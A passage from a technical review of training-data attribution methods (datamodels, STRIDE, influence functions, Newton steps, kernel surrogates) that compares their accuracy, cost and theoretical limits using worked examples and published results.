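| Shortest quarter | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
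| Second quarter | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Third quarter | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Longest quarter | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

MAGE reconstructs the longer half of the rows almost perfectly but recovers little of the rest. Its relative error for the whole matrix is 0.0045, but the average relative error of a row is 0.447. The exact scores have an LDS of 0.88 even in the shortest quarter of rows, so the small scores contain information that MAGE misses.

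MAGE is the better choice when large effects matter most, such as when finding the examples that change the total loss. SPELL is better when every query matters equally. Chen and colleagues found that the lengths of the query gradients rank the rows of Y with rank correlations of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyStories, so we can check how uneven the rows are before running any passes. SPELL might also be able to use these lengths from the first round, although ranking the rows correctly doesn't guarantee that the lengths have the right proportions.

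### Mixing training examples instead of queries

MAGE and SPELL require the queries before the passes begin. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) avoids this by varying the training examples' weights along random directions. Each direction has one entry per example, and a forward pass computes how the final parameters change as the weights move along it. After storing the results for K directions, we can estimate how deleting any set of examples would affect any query. For each direction, we multiply the query's rate of change along that direction by the sum of the direction's entries over the deleted examples, then average over the directions and rescale. The contributions of the other examples cancel on average.

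Gunn also stores higher derivatives along each direction, which capture interactions that a sum of scores omits. The directions have complex entries because the unwanted terms in the higher derivatives would not cancel with real entries. For training procedures whose higher derivatives shrink fast enough, a condition the paper calls stability, Gunn proves that the error is at most ε times a factor that depends on the stability and the number of deletions. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in the proof require about 62,000 directions, each with its own pass through training.

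Gunn trained microgpt, a minimal language model, on names for 1,000 steps with one name per step. To test the method, Gunn deleted the 18 names that contain the letter "x" and used 500 directions to predict the loss on the name "max". Second- and third-order predictions were more accurate than linear ones. The derivatives shrank as quickly as the theory requires, but Gunn did not examine how this changes with larger models or datasets.

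The effect of deleting random examples from a large dataset would be harder to predict. If the scores average about zero, the noise in the linear estimate is about √(n/(2K)) times the typical effect of deleting a few random examples, where n is the number of training examples and K is the number of directions. With 50,000 examples and 500 directions, the noise is about seven times the effect. The names with an "x" are probably an easier case, because their effects on the loss for "max" should mostly add up instead of cancelling.

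## Fitting a linear surrogate to retrained models

We can also find the scores of a linear surrogate without gradients. We train models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on the query, and use linear regression to predict the output from which examples were in the subset. The LDS also uses retrained models, but only to test a surrogate.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the approach. A *datamodel* predicts the output on one query from the list of training examples used, without looking at their content. The procedure is as follows:

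1. Choose a fraction α and draw m random subsets, each with that fraction of the n training examples.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its output on the query. For classifiers, the output is the *margin*, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.
3. Write the subsets as a table W with one row per model and one column per training example. An entry is 1 if the model's subset contains the example and 0 if not, so each row is a list of data weights.
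4. Let y be the list of outputs. Find the intercept c and the scores τ that minimise (1/m)‖c + Wτ − y‖² + λ(|τ₁| + … + |τₙ|).
5. Choose the λ that gives the best predictions for models left out of the fit.

Each query needs its own regression, but all queries can use the same trained models. The regressions use only the training subsets and the model outputs, so the models don't need to be saved.

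Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin because it varies more across models than correctness does. For over 30% of the test images, either every model was right or every model was wrong, so a regression on correctness would have no variation to fit.

They trained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images:

| Fraction of the data | Models trained | Models that saw a given image | Average accuracy |
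|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 71.6% |
| 20% | 750,000 | 150,000 | 81.6% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 | 89.6% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 450,000 | 91.8% |

They trained another 825,000 models on satellite images.

To test the fit on CIFAR-10, they drew new subsets with half the data, trained 100 models on each and averaged the margins. The predicted and average margins had a correlation above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test images, so it includes differences between easy and hard images, which the intercepts alone would capture. The relationship was also nearly linear for each of three random images plotted separately.

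The penalty in step 4 matters even when there are more models than scores to estimate. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 models predicted new outputs less accurately than datamodels fitted to 10,000 models with the best λ. When ordinary least squares estimates 50,000 scores from 300,000 noisy outputs, it increases the squared error of each prediction by about a fifth (50,000/250,000) of the variance of the training noise.

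Ilyas and colleagues prove that when ordinary least squares is fit to models trained on random halves of the data, each example's score approaches, as the number of models grows, the average output of the models trained on that example minus the average output of the rest. Feldman and Zhang had used this difference as an influence score in 2020.

### How the scores depend on subset size

A fitted score describes the effect of an example in training sets of one particular size. In the four-label model, the output after training on two labels is their mean. The scores −2, −1, 0 and 3, which are twice the slopes at full weight, predict all six possible outputs exactly with an intercept of 5. However, these scores overstate the effect of removing a single label from the full set. They predict that removing the label 11 lowers the output by 3, but it actually falls by 2.

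Subset size also affects which examples get high scores. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a typical photo of a plane in a blue sky. Large random subsets nearly always contain enough similar photos, so the model's output on the plane photo hardly varies and each similar photo gets a score near zero, even if removing all of them would change the prediction. Small subsets sometimes lack most of the group, so the regression can detect the group's effect and divide it among its members. Large subsets work better for an unusual image whose prediction depends on just a few training images.

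In a simulation that supported this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues fitted minimum-norm linear regressions to subsets of 125 examples that belonged to overlapping groups. Scores from large subsets best predicted the effect of removing small groups, and scores from small subsets best predicted the effect of removing large ones. With real networks, small subsets have the further drawback that their scores describe a much weaker classifier. Models trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 are right 72% of the time, compared with 93% for models trained on all of it.

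### Fewer models than examples

Large models take too long to train for m to exceed n, so the regression is underdetermined, and many lists of scores fit the outputs equally well. To see how much can still be learned from the outputs, suppose that they are exactly additive and free of noise. Subtracting α from every entry of W and the average output from every entry of y removes the intercept and leaves y = Wτ.

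Each output is then the inner product of τ with one row of W. The minimum-norm solution is

W⁺y = W⁺Wτ,

the projection of τ onto the span of the rows. Random subsets treat all examples alike, so the projection keeps, on average, the same fraction of the squared length of every score vector whose entries sum to zero. (The sum itself doesn't matter, because all the subsets have the same size.) The span has m of the n − 1 remaining dimensions, so this fraction is m/(n − 1), or about m/n.

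The four-label model shows this with a single subset. The true scores (−2, −1, 0, 3) have a squared length of 14. Training on the labels 5 and 11 gives an output of 8, which is 3 above the average. The row of W is (−½, −½, ½, ½), so the minimum-norm scores are (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5), with a squared length of 9. The labels 5 and 11 get equal credit, although only the 11 raised the output. Training on 3 and 11 gives scores with a squared length of 4, and training on 1 and 11 gives 1. The other three subsets repeat these values, so the average squared length is 14/3, a third of that of the true scores.

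If the projection keeps a fraction m/n of the squared length, the correlation between the estimated and true scores is about √(m/n). The correlation between predicted and true outputs on new random subsets is the same. With m = n/10, it is about 0.32. A correlation of 0.9 requires m = 0.81n, or 40,500 models for CIFAR-10.

Truncated SVD does not help here. With m = n/10, the largest singular value of the centred table is only about twice the smallest, so there are no weak directions to drop. The missing part of τ lies outside the span of the rows. As m approaches n, damping becomes useful because the smallest singular values fall towards zero and noise in the outputs becomes a problem.

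### Why an L1 penalty helps when few examples matter

The penalty in step 4 is an *L1 penalty*, which penalises the sum of the absolute scores instead of the sum of their squares. For the equation 3d₁ + 4d₂ = 25 from the first section, the minimum-norm solution is (3, 4), whose absolute values add up to 7, but the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 6.25). Minimising absolute values concentrates the total on the most effective entries instead of spreading it over all of them, as minimising squares does. With m models, the L1 problem always has a solution with at most m non-zero scores.

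Suppose that only one of 50,000 examples affects the query, and we train 30 models on random halves of the data. The outputs take two values, depending on whether the subset contains that example. The chance that at least one other example appears in exactly the same subsets, or in exactly the subsets that omit the first, is about 1 in 10,000. If none does, the L1 solution assigns the entire effect to the right example, because any other combination that reproduces the outputs has a larger sum of absolute values. The minimum-norm solution recovers only 30/50,000, or 0.06%, of the squared length of the true coefficient vector.

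If k examples matter, the number of models required grows roughly as k log(n/k) instead of n. The field that studies such problems is called *compressive sensing*. The L1 penalty also shrinks the large scores. If the columns of the table were perpendicular and equally long, the L1 solution would move every least-squares score towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. TRAK's last step does the same to its gradient-based scores.

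L1 recovery fails when thousands of examples each contribute a little, because a solution with at most m non-zero scores misses most of them. Other methods cannot do much better without further information about the examples. If the true scores are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the minimum-norm solution has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, because the outputs contain no information about the part of τ outside the span.

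The L1 penalty produces zeros whether or not influence is sparse, so a sparse result does not confirm that it is. The accuracy of predictions for held-out models is better evidence. On CIFAR-10, the L1 penalty improved these predictions compared with no penalty, but this does not show that it works better than damping.

### STRIDE

In June 2026, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, proposed a way to keep the sparse regression without retraining any models. The method shifts a trained model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. It works as follows:

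1. Assign each training example to 10 of 1,000 subsets at random. Each subset then holds about 1% of the data.
2. Freeze the trained model and take its activations at a late layer. A small network, shared by all the subsets, compresses them to 32 numbers.
3. For each subset, learn a *steering operator* that turns these numbers into a shift, which changes the model's predictions.
4. Train the operators with three goals. Each should lower the loss on its own subset and leave predictions on other examples nearly unchanged, and the responses to different operators should fit an additive model.
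5. Apply each operator to the query and record how far the loss falls. This gives 1,000 numbers.
6. Find the scores by L1-penalised regression of these numbers on the table of subsets. A positive score means that the example lowers the loss.

Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as mimicking retraining, but they learn only from the frozen model and the training data. Each operator measures what happens to the query when we push the model to do better on one subset. This may not match the effect of training with or without that subset, so tests against retrained models are needed to show how accurate the method is.

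#### Whether the recovery theorem applies

Dagli and colleagues support step 6 with a theorem from compressive sensing. If the responses are exactly additive, at most k examples matter, and the subsets overlap little enough, then minimising the sum of absolute values recovers every score exactly. For k = 50 and their largest dataset of 11.4 million examples, the estimated number of subsets needed, k log(n/k), is about 617, fewer than the 1,000 they use. However, this estimate leaves out a constant factor.

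The overlap condition fails for k = 50. It requires that, for any 100 examples, more than 833 subsets contain at least one of them. When each example is in 10 of 1,000 subsets, only about 634 subsets contain at least one of 100 random examples. Recovery may still work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Dagli and colleagues also tried subsets that each held about half the data, which lowered the LDS from about 0.16–0.18 to 0.13–0.15. They see this as support for using small subsets with little overlap. But in theory such dense tables also allow sparse recovery, and improving half the training data is a different task for the operator than improving 1%, so the drop could come from either the denser table or the different task.

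#### Results on language models

The main test used four language models trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. The LDS used 500 queries and 256 subsets, each containing 30% of the data. AirRep is a text encoder trained to predict the effects of data subsets, GTE is a general-purpose text encoder, and TF-IDF compares the words in two texts.

| Method | LDS, 286M parameters | LDS, 537M | LDS, 897M | LDS, 1.38B | Hours |
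|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – | 116.1 |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |

STRIDE has the highest LDS at every size, though all the values are low. A minimum-norm solution from 1,000 random subsets of 11.4 million examples would reach an LDS of only about 0.01, even without noise. STRIDE therefore depends heavily on the sparsity assumption and on what the operators learn from the text.

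The abstract of *STRIDE* on the ICLR website describes the method as orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. In the table, it is 12 times as fast as AirRep and 5 times as fast as LoGRA, but the times for those two methods on the largest model are extrapolated. GTE takes less than a third of STRIDE's time.

Results for fine-tuning were mixed. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, STRIDE had a higher LDS than AirRep on two instruction datasets (0.243 against 0.226 and 0.161 against 0.151). AirRep had a higher LDS on a third (0.211 against 0.193) and on a safety dataset (0.461 against 0.400), although the safety comparison used only five subsets. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, the gradient methods LoGRA and TracIn both had a higher LDS than STRIDE.

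The number of non-zero scores per query was typically 53 to 56 in the main test but 16,732 to 80,672 in fine-tuning. An L1 solution fitted to 1,000 subsets never needs more than 1,000 non-zero scores, so the solver may have stopped before it converged in fine-tuning.

Two further tests give less support than the LDS. Dagli and colleagues used a version of the tail-patch test that subtracts the log-probability gain from training on random examples. By their definition, a useful method should score above zero, but 10 of the 12 values in the main setting are negative, and all are smaller than 0.013 in magnitude. They interpret negative values as success, contradicting their own definition.

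In the other test, they fine-tuned models on data that contained 100 copies of each of several benchmark problems. They then used each copied problem as the query and checked whether it appeared among the 100 highest-scoring or 100 lowest-scoring training examples. LoGRA found 62% of the problems and STRIDE found 33%. The two methods together found 74%, so STRIDE found some that LoGRA missed.

### Cost compared with gradient methods

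Training one CIFAR-10 model on half the data took Ilyas and colleagues 17 seconds on an A100 GPU, so the 300,000 models for that subset size took about 59 GPU-days. That is roughly as much compute as 150,000 training runs on the full data. They used the same models to fit datamodels for all 10,000 test images. Computing exact metagradients for those images would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 full-data runs, though the results would apply to only one particular model. For fewer test images, metagradients take proportionally less compute, while datamodels would still need all 300,000 models.

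*TRAK* reports matching the LDS of datamodels in a hundredth to a thousandth of the time, on CIFAR-10 and on a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify text. The paper treats datamodels as an accurate standard that often takes too much compute to use. Fitting them well may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models, while estimating the LDS requires only 100 to 500.

Retraining a language model even a few hundred times takes a lot of compute. Training the largest model in STRIDE's tests once on each of 256 subsets would take roughly a year on the single H100 GPU that Dagli and colleagues list, assuming six operations per parameter per token. STRIDE computes its scores in 9.9 hours.

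In the GPT2-small experiment from the discussion of LoRIF, fitting minimum-norm scores to the outputs for the 100 random subsets would give a correlation of about 0.02 on new subsets, even without noise. By comparison, LoGRA has an LDS of 0.31 and EK-FAC has 0.39. A retrained model gives one number per query, which depends on all the scores, whereas the gradients give a separate estimate for every training example.

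## How well linear surrogates predict retraining

A low LDS can mean that a method's scores are wrong. It can also mean that no set of scores would have predicted retraining well, because the effects of the training examples are not additive. More accurate gradients or curvature can fix only the first problem.

### Two sources of error

Suppose we draw random training subsets from a fixed distribution. Let F be the model's output on the query after training on a subset, averaged over training randomness. Let L be the linear surrogate that predicts F with the smallest expected squared error over these subsets, and let P be the surrogate that an attribution method supplies.

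The remainder F − L is uncorrelated with every linear surrogate. If it were correlated with one, adding a multiple of that surrogate to L would reduce the error. The expected squared errors therefore add up:

E(F − P)² = E(F − L)² + E(L − P)².

The first term on the right is the *additivity error*, which remains even with the best possible scores. The second is the *score error*, which comes from the method. Ordinary correlations multiply instead:

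corr(P, F) = corr(P, L) × corr(L, F).

If the best surrogate has a correlation of 0.9 with the retrained outputs and a method's surrogate has a correlation of 0.4 with the best one, the method's surrogate has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 with the outputs. The LDS uses ranks, so it follows this product rule only approximately.

### What exact scores achieve

The table shows the LDS of MAGIC, whose scores are the exact slopes of the output with respect to the data weights. All the tests fixed the training randomness.

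| Experiment | Training data removed | LDS of exact slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| | 5% | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues, TinyStories fine-tuning | 1% | 0.995 |
| | 5% | 0.996 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, instruction tuning of Gemma-2B | 1% | 0.97 |

When 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) is removed, the sum of the removed images' scores predicts the result of retraining well. At 5%, or 2,500 images, the LDS falls to 0.78. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation and square it, the surrogate explains about 60% of the variation. Ilyas and Engstrom tested removals of up to 20% and found that the surrogate's accuracy kept falling, which they attribute to the curvature of the output as a function of the data weights.

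Fine-tuning on TinyStories shows no such decline. One likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and uses only 2,048 passages, so removing a hundred of them moves the final parameters less than removing 2,500 images when training from scratch.

These values are an upper limit for methods that estimate the slopes at full weight. Other linear surrogates could exceed them, because the best scores for subsets with 95% of the data can differ from the slopes.

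Ilyas and Engstrom ran TRAK and EK-FAC in the same tests. They had an LDS of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data removed, and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Dividing 0.25 by 0.96 gives a correlation of about 0.26 between their surrogates and the exact one, so errors in their scores account for nearly all of the shortfall. Their predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude, while MAGIC's had the right scale.

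The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which are designed to predict the average over training runs. This test measures how well they predict one particular run, which Ilyas and Engstrom describe as harder. Perfect predictions for individual runs would give perfect predictions of the average, but the reverse is not true.

### Why LDS values from different tests are not comparable

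Training randomness and subset size both affect the highest LDS a method can reach. Suppose that in models trained on random halves of the data, the choice of data and the random seed contribute equally to the variance of the output. A perfect surrogate would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with the output of a single run. Averaging five runs per subset would raise this to 0.91.

If effects are additive, removing a random fraction r of the examples produces variance proportional to r(1 − r). Removing 1% therefore produces about 1/25 of the variance that removing half does, while the noise from the seed stays about the same. If the seed varies between runs, the perfect surrogate's correlation with a single run would fall from 0.71 to about 0.2.

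With a fixed seed, smaller removals raise the LDS instead of lowering it, because there is no seed noise to hide small effects and the weights stay close to the point where MAGIC measures the slopes. We therefore cannot tell which method has the better scores by comparing an LDS of 0.91 for 1% removals with a fixed seed to EK-FAC's 0.39 on GPT2-small, which was measured on random halves with five models each. Even tests that look the same can give different values, such as the two CIFAR-10 results of 0.91 and 0.96.

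### Two copies of the same example

The simplest case of additivity error involves two copies of one training example. Suppose the output on a query is 1 if at least one copy is in the training set and 0 otherwise. If each copy is included independently with probability ½, the best linear surrogate gives each copy a score of 0.5 and has an intercept of 0.25.

| Copies present | Output after retraining | Prediction of the best linear surrogate |
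|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

The output has a variance of 3/16 and the errors have a variance of 1/16, so the surrogate explains two thirds of the variance. Its correlation with the output across random subsets is about 0.82, which would count as an excellent result in most of the tests in the preceding sections. Yet the surrogate predicts that removing either copy alone from the full training set will lower the output by 0.5, when the output does not change.

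The scores also depend on the fraction α of the data that each subset keeps. The best score for each copy is 1 − α. When α is 0.1, each copy scores 0.9 and the surrogate explains 95% of the variance. When α is 0.99, each copy scores 0.01 and the surrogate explains only 2%, but there is very little variance to explain, because only one subset in 10,000 is missing both copies.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, prove a general formula for this shift. Let f(w) be a smooth function of the data weights, with gradient ∇f and matrix of second derivatives M, both taken at full weight. If each example is present with probability α and the third derivatives are small, the scores fitted to many retrained models are approximately

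∇f + (α − 1)M**1** + ((1 − 2α)/2) diag(M),

where **1** is a list of ones and diag(M) is the diagonal of M. The first two terms estimate the slope at weights of α instead of 1. The third corrects for the curvature in each example's own weight, because a real subset either contains an example or does not.

For the two copies, we can use f(w) = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂, which gives the right output for all four combinations. Its first derivatives are zero at full weight, and its only non-zero second derivatives are the two mixed ones, both −1. The formula gives 1 − α for each copy, so influence functions (α = 1) and datamodels (α = 0.5) would assign scores of 0 and 0.5 to the same example. Both scores are correct, but they describe different changes to the training set.

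Influence-function scores and fitted scores agree if the second derivatives are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a nearly additive binary classification problem. The influence-function scores had a correlation of 0.97 with true leave-one-out effects, and the fitted scores had one of 0.98.

### Interactions of every order

Harmonic analysis extends the calculation for two copies to any number of examples. Saunshi and colleagues (2023) apply it to attribution in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. Let sᵢ be 1 if example i is in the training set and −1 if it is not. For random halves, in which each example is present with probability ½, every function of the training set has exactly one expansion of the form

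F = c₀ + Σ cᵢsᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖsᵢsⱼsₖ + …,

where the sums run over single examples, pairs, triples and so on. Each product of signs has mean 0 and variance 1, and different products are uncorrelated. The variance of F is therefore the sum of all the squared coefficients except c₀².

The best linear surrogate keeps c₀ and the terms for single examples. Since sᵢ changes by 2 when we add example i, the score of that example is 2cᵢ. The additivity error is the sum of the squared coefficients for pairs and larger groups. For the two copies, the expansion is

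F = ¾ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ − ¼s₁s₂,

so two of the three squared coefficients belong to single examples.

The expansion also gives the exact effect of removing example i from the full training set. There every sign is 1, and switching sᵢ to −1 lowers the output by twice the sum of all the coefficients that involve i:

2(cᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ + Σⱼₖ cᵢⱼₖ + …).

For one of the two copies, this is 2(¼ − ¼) = 0. The fitted score 2cᵢ omits the interactions, whose signs average out over random subsets but all equal 1 in the full set. Small interactions can change leave-one-out effects a lot if they mostly have the same sign, because each of 50,000 training examples belongs to 49,999 pairs.

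More copies make the linear fit worse. The next table assumes that a single copy is enough to make the output 1, so removing all the copies lowers the output by 1 no matter how many there are.

| Copies | Score of each copy | Sum of scores | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1% |

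When the training data contains ten copies of an example, a random half of the data nearly always includes at least one, so the linear surrogate assigns no effect to any single copy, even though the ten together affect the model.

We can estimate the additivity error without computing any attribution scores. We train one model on a random half of the data and another on a second subset, which keeps each example's status (present or absent) with probability ρ and redraws it otherwise. We repeat this for many pairs of subsets and measure the correlation between the paired outputs. A term involving d examples contributes ρᵈ times its share of the variance to this correlation, so the correlation is exactly ρ if the effects are purely additive.

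For two copies and ρ = ½, the correlation is ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × ¼, or about 0.42. In general, if the measured correlation is c, single examples account for between (c − ρ²)/(ρ − ρ²) and c/ρ of the variance, which here is between 0.67 and 0.83. Noise from the random seed also lowers the correlation, so we would have to fix the seed or average over several runs.

Some training procedures may have no good additive surrogate. Ilyas and Engstrom cite a result from Saunshi and colleagues that no attribution method with a natural additivity property can be accurate if the output does not respond smoothly to the data weights. Nearly all known methods have this additivity property.

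### Why summed influences underestimate removals

Even in convex problems such as logistic regression, the sum of individual influence estimates tends to underestimate the effect of removing a group of training examples, because it doesn't account for how removing the group reduces the curvature of the loss.

If a model outputs the mean of its 1,000 labels and we remove 100 of them, the output changes by the sum of the removed residuals divided by 900. Influence functions divide by 1,000 instead, so they predict only 90% of the change. Rescaled influence functions divide each example's score by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is its leverage, to correct for the curvature that the example removes on its own. Each leverage here is 0.001, so the prediction rises only to 90.1%. The rescaled scores do not account for the curvature removed with the other 99 examples.

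One Newton step for the whole group does. It inverts the Hessian H₋ of the loss on the remaining data and moves the parameters by

H₋⁻¹Σgᵢ,

where the sum runs over the gradients of the removed examples. As with a single example, the step is exact for squared error. The difference is greatest for duplicates. Suppose two copies of an example with input 1 and label 1 are the only data that constrain a parameter, and a ridge penalty of 0.01 pulls that parameter towards zero. The fitted value is 0.995, and removing both copies reduces it to 0. Summed influence functions predict a drop of 0.005, rescaled ones predict 0.010, and the Newton step predicts 0.995.

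The Newton step needs a new inverse for every group. Its predictions are also not additive, so we cannot find the most influential group by sorting the examples by their individual influence.

#### Experiments with rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compared influence functions, rescaled influence functions and the Newton step on five classification datasets of images, emails and sounds, using logistic regression on fixed features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, either at random or in clusters of similar examples. Influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal. Rescaled influence functions nearly always stayed close to both the Newton step and the refitted model, although they were visibly less accurate on the sound recordings.

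Earlier studies had found that influence functions underestimate group effects but often rank groups correctly. Rubinstein and Hopkins attribute this to the missing rescaling factor, 1/(1 − hᵢ). If the factor is similar for all examples, leaving it out shrinks every prediction by about the same proportion and preserves their order. When they classified images of cats and dogs, influence functions also ranked the groups incorrectly and rescaling corrected the order, so the factors must have varied more.

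They also prove a bound on the distance between the rescaled prediction and the Newton step. For linear regression with n random examples and d features, a rough calculation from the bound gives a small relative error when far fewer than n/√d examples are removed. Their experiments used 9,600 images and 2,048 features, so n/√d is about 212. An earlier guarantee for plain influence functions held only for up to about n/d² removals, which is less than one example here.

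#### How the errors grow

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) drops the assumption in earlier proofs that the loss curves strongly everywhere. This assumption is false for logistic regression, where the curvature vanishes as the parameters grow. With realistic amounts of regularisation, the error bounds from those proofs could grow with the size of the dataset.

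The new proof needs strong curvature only near the end of the Newton step. It has two parts:

1. If the Hessian changes little along the step, the gradient of the remaining loss is small where the step ends.
2. If the loss curves strongly around that point, a small gradient means that a minimum must be nearby. For a convex loss, this is the retrained model.

They then calculate the errors for logistic regression with random Gaussian features when the number of removed examples k and the number of features d are both well below √n. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

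| Quantity | Random group | Worst-case group |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the Newton step | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Distance from influence functions to the Newton step | (√(k³d) + √(kd³))/n² | (k² + √(kd³))/n² |
| Distance from rescaled influence functions to the Newton step | at most (kd + √(k³d))/n² | at most (k² + kd)/n² |

These expressions are easier to interpret as relative errors. In this model, removing a random group of k examples moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n. Dividing the gap between influence functions and the Newton step by this distance gives a relative gap of about (k + d)/n. The d/n term is the average leverage, which rescaling accounts for. The k/n term is the fraction of data removed, as in the example of the mean.

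To correct the second term as well, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the rescaled prediction by n/(n − k). For random groups, the result differs from the Newton step by at most kd/n². In the example with 1,000 labels, the corrected prediction is 100.1% of the true change. In their tests on film reviews and on synthetic data with 65,536 examples and 512 features, the doubly rescaled prediction and the Newton step were both substantially more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large removals.

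This improvement does not change the LDS, because n/(n − k) is the same for all its subsets and so does not affect their ranks. The correction matters when we need the size of an effect, for example to decide how much noise to add to a model after deleting someone's data. Both papers assume a convex loss in their main results and use only logistic regression in their experiments, so the gains may not carry over to full neural networks.

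### Kernel surrogates

If additivity error is the main problem, we can replace the linear surrogate with one that allows interactions. Zhang and colleagues do this for *task attribution*, which estimates how each training task, such as translation or arithmetic, affects performance on a target task. There may be only ten or so tasks, so they have far fewer possible interactions than individual training examples do.

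Their method uses kernel ridge regression. Each training set is a list s of zeros and ones that records which tasks it includes. The similarity of two training sets is

k(s, s′) = exp(−γ‖s − s′‖²),

where ‖s − s′‖² is the number of tasks that only one of them includes. To predict the loss for a new set of tasks, the surrogate adds up its similarities to the observed sets, each multiplied by a fitted coefficient. The score of a task is then the prediction for all tasks minus the prediction without that task.

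When fitted to all four combinations of the two copies with almost no ridge penalty, such a surrogate reproduces the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. It therefore correctly gives each copy a leave-one-out effect of zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared the residual errors of linear and kernel surrogates in four settings:

| Setting | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 1.5 |
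| In-context learning (examples in a language model's prompt) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with several objectives | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The improvement is large in the first two settings, but in the last it is no larger than the reported uncertainty. Overall, the reported correlation with leave-one-out effects was 25% higher for kernel scores than for linear surrogates and influence functions. The gain was up to 42% for modular arithmetic, where the rule to learn can be strongly non-additive, and 5% for reinforcement learning.

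The method linearises the model's outputs in its parameters and uses gradients to estimate the result of training on each set of tasks, which avoids most of the retraining. It does not assume that this result is linear in the data weights. The average error of the linearised outputs ranged from 0.4% in reinforcement learning to 2.4% in modular arithmetic.

These results probably do not extend to thousands of individual examples. If two random halves are drawn from a dataset of 50,000 examples, about 25,000 examples, give or take a few hundred, will be in one half but not the other. All pairs of subsets are therefore about equally similar, so the kernel provides little information about which interactions matter. A surrogate with one coefficient per pair of examples would have 1.25 billion coefficients.

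### What influence functions estimate

Critics of influence functions also question what the scores estimate, since neural networks usually violate the theory's assumptions about convergence and curvature. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues review these objections in *Under the Influence* (2026). They credit Bae and colleagues' *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) with showing that the usual remedies, such as damping, move the scores away from the leave-one-out effect.

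Damped influence scores better predict the effect of removing a label when the model has to stay near its old parameters than when it is retrained freely. In the four-label model, removing the label 11 and retraining freely lowers the output from 5 to 3, a drop of 2. With a damping of 4, the influence score is only 6/(4 + 4) = 0.75. But if retraining starts from the trained model and adds a penalty of 2(θ − 5)² for moving away from it, the output drops by 0.86, which is close to the score.

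A damped method with a low LDS may therefore have accurately predicted the effect of a different kind of retraining. However, its predictions of what would have happened without the data, which the LDS tests, are still poor.

### Do high-scoring examples have the right content?

Users of attribution often read the highest-scoring examples to find out where a model learned something. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this use in three steps:

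1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Rank the training sentences by influence on these items, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

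The researchers trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the grammatical property being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. They measured influence with plain gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which uses a curvature matrix built from compressed gradients. They compared these methods with BM25, a standard search formula that matches words.

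The second step confirmed that the separated sentences mattered for grammar. In the largest model, removing sentences with negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that need a negation) lowered accuracy on those items from 86% to 54%, close to chance. Removing the sentences behind the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only about 3 to 4 percentage points, so few facts qualified for the third step.

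The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the property. The last row is for a model trained on Wikipedia, and the other rows are for the largest model trained on general text.

| Property | Best influence method | Comparison with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | up to 86% | influence better |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about equal |
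| Negative polarity items | up to 51% | influence better |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | BM25 found 100% |
| Facts, general text | up to 35% | influence better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | influence better |

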